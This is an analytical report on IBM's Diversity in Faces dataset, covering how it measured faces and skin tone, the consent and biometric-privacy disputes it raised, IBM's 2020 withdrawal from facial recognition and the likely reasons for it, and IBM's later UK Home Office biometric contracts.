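The three craniofacial schemes use landmarks, which are fixed anatomical points such as the corners of the eyes and the tip of the chin. Free software called DLIB marked 68 points on each face, and Merler and colleagues used these to locate 19 of the 47 landmarks in a standard manual of face measurement. The rest is simple arithmetic. The nasal index, for example, is the width of the nose divided by its height, so average values of 13.6 and 23.2 give an index of about 0.59. IBM included such measures because skin colour alone is a poor guide to how faces differ.

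For skin colour the team used the individual typology angle (ITA):

ITA = arctan((L − 50) / b) × 180 / π

Here L is the lightness of a pixel, from 0 for black to 100 for white, and b is its yellowness. A higher angle means lighter skin. Software picked out the skin on the forehead, chin and both cheeks, smoothed the values, took the peak value in each region and averaged the four peaks.

ITA needs no dermatologist, which made it practical for a million faces. But the formula uses the colours in the photograph, which depend on the light and the camera. A patch of skin with L at 60 and b at 15 scores about 34 degrees. If the photographer underexposes the picture so that L drops to 45 and b stays the same, the score falls to about −18 degrees. Merler and colleagues cite a South African study of 556 people in which ITA closely tracked a standard measure of melanin, but they could not measure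 the skin of the people in the Flickr photographs.

The age and gender predictions came from an existing neural network, which the team warned was "not likely to be fair" because of its narrow training data. The published averages support the warning. Three human annotators labelled each face and had to choose between male and female, the same two labels Watson used. They divided the faces almost equally, while the network's gender scores averaged 0.27 on a scale from 0 to 1. A well-calibrated score would have averaged close to 0.5, so the network seems to have leaned heavily towards one label.

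### How diverse the data was

Merler and colleagues borrowed their measures of diversity from ecology, where researchers use them to describe how many species live in a place and how evenly the animals are spread among them. For each of the 47 numbers they sorted the faces into bins and calculated

H = −Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ),

where pᵢ is the share of faces in bin i. Raising e to the power H gives the number of equally full bins that would be just as diverse. The human gender labels, split almost equally between two bins, gave an H of 0.693, which corresponds to two. Predicted age came to about five out of seven bins, and skin colour to about 5.9 out of seven. The craniofacial measures came to about 5.9 out of six.

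The team concluded from this that the craniofacial measures varied more than age and gender and captured differences that those two labels miss. It is plausible that they captured such differences, but the scores are weak evidence that they varied more, because H depends on where the bin edges lie. The spread of faces across the bins was almost perfectly even for all 28 craniofacial measures, which is unusual for body measurements because most people are near the average. A bell-shaped measurement sorted into six bins, each one standard deviation wide, would have an H of about 1.4, while all 28 measures had about 1.78. The most likely explanation is that the team set the bins to hold similar numbers of faces, in which case almost any large collection of faces would have shown the same even spread.

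The scores also cannot show whether DiF represented the world's population, and the team did not claim they did. The paper describes the images as "not completely balanced" because Flickr's users were not a representative group. The paper does not test whether training on DiF makes a classifier fairer. John Smith, a co-author, called the ten schemes "a great start" but incomplete, according to Biometric Update's *IBM launches public data set to further research into diversity*.

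### The dispute over consent

On 12 March 2019 NBC News reported that IBM had used the Flickr photographs without asking the photographers or the people in them. Jason Schultz, a law professor, told NBC that researchers often take whatever pictures they can find, according to Biometric Update's *Report questions ethics of image collection for AI facial biometric training datasets*.

IBM responded in a statement to Fortune, reproduced in *Millions of Flickr Photos Were Scraped to Train Facial Recognition Software* (Price, 2019). The company said that it had limited the dataset to annotations of publicly available images, that only verified researchers could access it, and that individuals could opt out. Opting out was hard because photographers had to email IBM links to the pictures they wanted removed, and Price points out that IBM had not revealed whose pictures it had. People who appeared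 in someone else's photograph were even less likely to find out that IBM had it.

The health-care lawyer David Harlow (2019) thought the coverage was unfair. In *IBM's Facial Recognition Database*, he objected to NBC's word "scraped" because the photographs had licences that allowed reuse. That fairly answers a complaint about copyright, but the photographers granted the licences. A copyright licence does not settle whether a company may measure the face of a wedding guest in the background of a picture, who had not agreed to anything.

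IBM's position on copyright was open to challenge too. Harvey (2021) notes in *IBM Diversity in Faces* that many of the licences required users to credit the photographer and that IBM credited nobody. Creative Commons, the organisation behind the licences, advises that anyone who distributes licensed works in a dataset must respect such conditions where copyright applies. But its president at the time, Ryan Merkley, had argued that fair use, an exception in US copyright law, allows people to use all types of content freely. IBM could also argue that it distributed annotations, not photographs. Harvey's project, Exposing.ai, later made part of the dataset's metadata searchable online so that Flickr users could check for their own pictures. The ten most common tags in the sample it analysed included "party", "family", "wedding" and "friends".

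According to Harvey, a photographer from Illinois sued IBM under the state's Biometric Information Privacy Act, which requires companies to get consent before they collect biometric data such as scans of face geometry. DiF's craniofacial measurements made it more exposed to such a claim than a plain collection of photographs would have been. The photographer sued on behalf of all Illinois residents whose biometric data was in the dataset, seeking $1,000 for each negligent violation and $5,000 for each intentional one. The case was still active when Harvey wrote.

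## What IBM ended in June 2020 and what it kept

IBM announced its exit from facial recognition on 8 June 2020, in a letter from its chief executive, Arvind Krishna, to five Democratic members of the US Congress. Two weeks earlier, a Minneapolis police officer had killed George Floyd, a Black man, and protests had since spread across the country. Meyer (2020) reported in *IBM pulls out of facial recognition, fearing racial profiling and mass surveillance* that Democrats introduced a police reform bill in Congress on the day of the letter.

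### What Krishna wrote

Krishna announced the exit in one sentence of his letter: "IBM no longer offers general purpose IBM facial recognition or analysis software." *IBM takes a stand on race and bias*, a commentary on the letter, includes its full text. Krishna wrote that IBM opposed the use of any technology, including other vendors' facial recognition, for racial profiling, mass surveillance, human rights abuses or anything else at odds with IBM's principles. He called for a national dialogue on "whether and how" US police should use facial recognition, and wanted vendors and users of AI to test it for bias and have the tests audited. He also backed several police reforms, including a federal registry of misconduct and changes to qualified immunity, the doctrine that protects officers from many civil rights lawsuits.

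Krishna did not define "general purpose," but it presumably meant products like Watson, which any developer could build into anything, rather than systems designed for one customer. Three years later, Biometric Update's *IBM facial recognition contract provokes debate on specifics, and ‘general purpose’ fear* pointed out that an IBM policy paper also left the phrase undefined.

The second "IBM" in Krishna's sentence also limits the exit to the company's own software. On a literal reading, IBM could still install or run another company's face-matching software, as long as the customer did not use it for a purpose Krishna opposed. He also did not rule out police customers, and called AI "a powerful tool that can help law enforcement keep citizens safe".

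In one respect the sentence is broader than the usual headline. It covers "analysis", the kind of task the Gender Shades audit had tested.

### The face method had already gone

IBM had withdrawn Watson's face method about nine months before the letter. Rivero (2020), in *The influential project that sparked the end of IBM’s facial recognition program*, linked to the service's release notes and reported that IBM "quietly removed" the tool from its public API in September 2019. IBM's developer documentation is consistent with this. An older version describes a service that identifies "scenes, objects, and faces", while a version from around the time the service closed mentions only scenes and objects and omits detect_faces from the list of methods. The later version is too recent to show when IBM removed the method, so the month comes from Rivero's report.

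IBM was still adding to the rest of the service in October 2019, when it made a tool for detecting objects in pictures generally available (IBM, 2019).

So the letter did not take away anything that a new Watson customer could have bought the day before. Its effect on existing customers is harder to establish. IBM told Rivero by email that it had spent months rolling back facial recognition for them. ASIS International's *IBM Discontinues Facial Recognition Business to Advance Racial Equality* cites an Axios report that IBM would go on supporting existing clients but would not "market, sell, or update these products". Both accounts could be true if IBM was winding down contracts one at a time, but neither includes a client's name or an end date for support.

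IBM's email to Rivero also went further than the letter. According to Rivero's summary, IBM had stopped researching, developing, marketing and selling facial recognition tools to any client, and did not use such tools itself. Krishna had not mentioned research, and "any client" leaves no obvious exception for specialised systems. IBM would continue to develop software that detects objects, such as crops for agricultural machines.

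### The closure of the whole service

On 7 January 2021 IBM stopped letting customers create new instances of Visual Recognition, which are copies of the service attached to their accounts. It supported existing instances until 1 December 2021 and warned that it would delete any that remained on that day.

IBM gave no reason in its closure notice. The letter is a poor explanation, because the service had lacked a face method for more than a year and IBM had just said that it would keep working on object detection. It seems more likely that IBM dropped the product for ordinary commercial reasons, though that is a guess.

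Customers lost more in the closure than in the withdrawal of the face method, because the closure also ended the custom classifiers they had trained on their own pictures. The documentation with the closure notice still lists a method for downloading some of these classifiers in Core ML, Apple's format for running models on its devices. Customers who could not use that format would probably have had to train a new classifier elsewhere, if they still had the pictures.

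### Why IBM left

Any explanation has to account for two events, the silent withdrawal in September 2019 and the public announcement in June 2020.

Krishna presented the exit as a matter of principle and traced that principle to 1953, when IBM's president, Thomas J. Watson Jr., told employees that the company would hire people regardless of "race, color or creed". There is better evidence for this explanation from November 2019, before the protests, when IBM's chief privacy officer, Christina Montgomery, and her colleague Ryan Hagemann described mass surveillance and racial profiling in *“Precision Regulation” and Facial Recognition* as uses that "must be off-limits". IBM also ended research as well as sales, which is more than a company would need to do for good publicity.

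But in the same paper, Montgomery and Hagemann argued against giving the technology up. "Why ban a technology that could save time, save money, or save lives?" they asked, and they described how police could use face matching to find suspects and missing children. Montgomery warned in Axios' *IBM calls for regulation to avoid facial recognition bans* (2019) that without public trust "you're going to see calls for bans". IBM's stated principle of restricting harmful uses does not explain why, two months earlier, the company had removed a tool that could count shoppers by age.

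Rivero argues that the audit led to IBM's withdrawal. In this account, the research exposed the errors, IBM responded with the Diversity in Faces dataset, which caused a scandal over consent, and IBM withdrew the method six months after the scandal. Maria De-Arteaga, who studies AI ethics, told Rivero that work by Gebru, Buolamwini and Raji "started this conversation". The dates are consistent with this account. The repaired model still mislabelled about one in six darker-skinned women in the re-audit, so keeping it would have meant another repair or more criticism. Krishna's demand for audited bias tests also resembles what the researchers had been requesting.

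Krishna did not mention the audit, and the fact that it came before IBM's exit doesn't show that it caused the exit. Microsoft went through the same audit, fixed its model and kept selling it. The research may have made the product a problem for IBM without being enough to end it.

The protests are by far the best explanation for IBM's announcement, though they cannot explain the withdrawal itself, which came before them. Meyer reports that, the week before the letter, the Algorithmic Justice League had warned that police could use facial recognition to target and misidentify people at demonstrations. According to ASIS International, BuzzFeed had obtained a memo authorising the US Drug Enforcement Administration to conduct covert surveillance of protesters. IBM had gone nine months without publicising the withdrawal, then announced it in a letter to lawmakers sponsoring a police reform bill.

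Leaving may also have cost IBM little. Rivero notes that Amazon and Microsoft sold facial recognition to more clients than IBM did, and IBM had already stopped offering it to new developers. The remaining business exposed the company to bad publicity and legal trouble. *IBM takes a stand on race and bias* similarly suggests that IBM wanted to avoid "possible lawsuits or boycotts" and expected to gain allies in government, though it also predicts that the decision would cost IBM some sales. Without revenue figures for the face products, it is hard to know how much IBM gave up.

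The low cost and the accumulated criticism together seem to me the most plausible explanation for what happened in September 2019, but IBM's public statements neither confirm nor rule out this explanation.

### What Amazon and Microsoft promised

Amazon and Microsoft made narrower commitments within days of the letter. In 2023, Wilding followed up on all three companies' commitments in *IBM promised to back off facial recognition*, an investigation for Liberty Investigates and The Verge.

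| Company | Commitment in June 2020 | Position in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| IBM | No general-purpose facial recognition or analysis software | Same wording, still undefined |
| Amazon | One-year pause on police use of its Rekognition software | Pause extended indefinitely in 2021 and still in force |
| Microsoft | No sales of facial recognition to US police departments until a national law governs its use | Company policy prohibits use by or for state or local police in the US |

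Both bans are limited. Amazon's covers only police departments' use of Rekognition's face comparison feature in criminal investigations. Microsoft's 2023 wording does not mention federal agencies or police outside the US. Both companies kept other customers, although a Microsoft change log refers to a formal approval process for access to its Face service.

On paper, IBM gave up more than Amazon and Microsoft did. But Amazon and Microsoft specified which customers they would turn away, so an outsider who found a city police department using their software would know that this violated the company's stated policy. IBM's promise covers only "general purpose" software, and IBM alone decides what that term includes.

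### Video analytics for the New York police

IBM worked for police well before Watson had its face method. Type Investigations (2018), working with The Intercept, drew on confidential IBM documents and interviews to describe software that IBM developed with the New York City Police Department (NYPD). IBM joined the city's surveillance programme in 2007 as a subcontractor, on a project worth $60.7 million over six years. Its software took stills of people from camera footage and tagged them by features such as clothing colour, so officers could search hours of video for someone in a red shirt.

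By 2012 IBM was using footage of New Yorkers to develop searches for people by age, gender, hair colour, facial hair and skin tone. The NYPD confirmed that a few counterterrorism officials had a test version that could search by skin tone. It said it had told them not to try that feature, to avoid any appearance of racial profiling. Rick Kjeldsen, a former IBM researcher on the project, called this account misleading. "No company is going to spend money where there's not customer interest," he said. The NYPD said it had licences for 512 cameras, tested the analytics on fewer than fifty, and stopped using the program in 2016.

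IBM then offered the NYPD a version that could search by ethnicity, which the department says it rejected because of that feature. In 2017 IBM released Intelligent Video Analytics 2.0, which worked with police body cameras and could tag people as "Asian", "Black" or "White". Campus police at California State University, Northridge, which had bought IBM's software, told Type Investigations that searches by features such as clothing, hair colour and skin tone had helped them find two suspects in a sexual assault case.

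This work is closer to facial analysis than to facial recognition in the strict sense. It could still support racial profiling without naming anyone, because an officer could search for every Black man who had passed a camera. IBM did not answer when Type Investigations asked in 2018 whether the programs were still available. The work predates Krishna's letter and so cannot break its promises, but it makes it important to know what "analysis software" covers. Krishna did not mention video analytics in the letter. He encouraged police to adopt body cameras and "modern data analytics techniques", which he presented as ways to make policing more accountable.

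### Export controls

IBM took a firmer position on selling face-matching software abroad. Shepardson (2020) reported in *IBM Says U.S. Should Adopt New Export Controls on Facial Recognition Systems* that in September 2020 IBM asked the US Commerce Department for limits on exporting such systems to repressive governments. IBM wanted the limits to focus on one-to-many systems, which could pick a dissident out of a crowd. According to Digital Watch's *IBM advocates for US to limit facial recognition exports*, IBM also asked the department to consider human rights records when grouping countries for export controls, and to seek matching restrictions from other governments through the Wassenaar Arrangement, an international agreement on exports of arms and dual-use technology.

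IBM had held this position since before the protests. In November 2019, Montgomery and Hagemann proposed controls on one-to-many systems, along with public reports on police use and a requirement for human review. IBM's commercial interest had since changed, and by September 2020 the controls would have fallen mainly on its former competitors. IBM was also unusually blunt in describing one-to-many matching, in words quoted by Wilding, as "the type of facial recognition technology most likely to be used for mass ...".

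### The Home Office contracts

Two months after Krishna's letter, IBM had a new police contract in Britain. Biometric Update's *Home Office signs £7M deal with IBM to build controversial biometric database* reported in August 2020 that IBM would supply an interface and platform for searching law enforcement databases. The searches would use the existing Police National Database's matching algorithm, so IBM would provide access to biometric matching without necessarily supplying the algorithm.

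A larger contract followed on 28 June 2023. In its award notice, the UK Home Office (2023) describes a platform for matching fingerprints and faces that IBM would develop in five stages. The first two concern police fingerprints. In the third, the Home Office moves its immigration records to new fingerprint and face algorithms. The fourth adds collections including passport records, and the fifth is "Facial matching for law enforcement use-case". The Home Office later corrected the price from £65.7 million including tax to £54.7 million excluding tax. The contract ends on 27 June 2028, according to a separate Home Office notice, but the department can extend it by up to three years.

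IBM spokesman Imtiaz Mufti told Wilding that the contract was consistent with the 2020 commitment. He said that IBM still did not offer general-purpose facial recognition, and that the platform would help police and immigration services identify suspects from a database, not conduct mass surveillance. He added that the platform could not accept video, which a system for spotting faces in a crowd would typically need. Matt Mahmoudi of Amnesty International replied that no one-to-many use of facial recognition is compatible with human rights law, and that IBM should stop selling it.

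Mufti's point about video answers only part of the objection. It distinguishes the platform from live facial recognition, in which cameras scan passers-by. But a platform that accepts only photographs could still support retrospective facial recognition, in which police take a still from a security camera or phone and search for that face afterwards. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of tests on a new police algorithm describes this procedure.

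The algorithm probably comes from Idemia, a biometrics company, rather than IBM, because the Home Office selected an Idemia algorithm for its new national police service. Idemia had supplied the department's fingerprint matcher since winning a contract in 2018, and Biometric Update's *IDEMIA awarded fingerprint contract by UK Home Office Biometrics Programme* noted then that the same engine could match faces. The IBM award notice and the 2025 summary both refer to "strategic facial matching", which suggests that IBM's platform is meant to run or connect to Idemia's software, but this is an inference because the summary does not mention IBM.

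If it is right, the contract fits the letter's literal wording, because IBM is supplying a specialised system with another vendor's face matcher, for a use it does not regard as mass surveillance. The contract is much harder to reconcile with IBM's statement to Rivero that it had stopped selling facial recognition tools to any client. IBM could reply that it sells the platform and not the tool, but customers buy such a platform to match faces and fingerprints. The contract is also in some tension with IBM's warning about one-to-many systems, even if that warning was about exports to repressive governments.

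TechSpot reported in 2023 that IBM had apparently removed the web page with Krishna's letter in early 2022. The removal came more than a year before the award, and companies take down old pages for many reasons, so it is weak evidence of a policy change. IBM's website still carries the 2019 paper against blanket bans.

The Home Office's planned facial recognition service for police was close to use by 2026. In March, the Home Office minister Sarah Jones told Parliament in a written answer, *Police: Biometrics* (2026), that the government would invest £26 million in a national facial recognition system and that police would test it "in the coming months". She said independent tests had found settings at which the new algorithm showed no statistically significant bias. A 2026 briefing by POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office, lists NEC, Cognitec and Idemia among the main suppliers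 of facial recognition software to British police, but not IBM. On 4 November, the government announced planned safeguards for police use of the technology and an independent watchdog in the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026).
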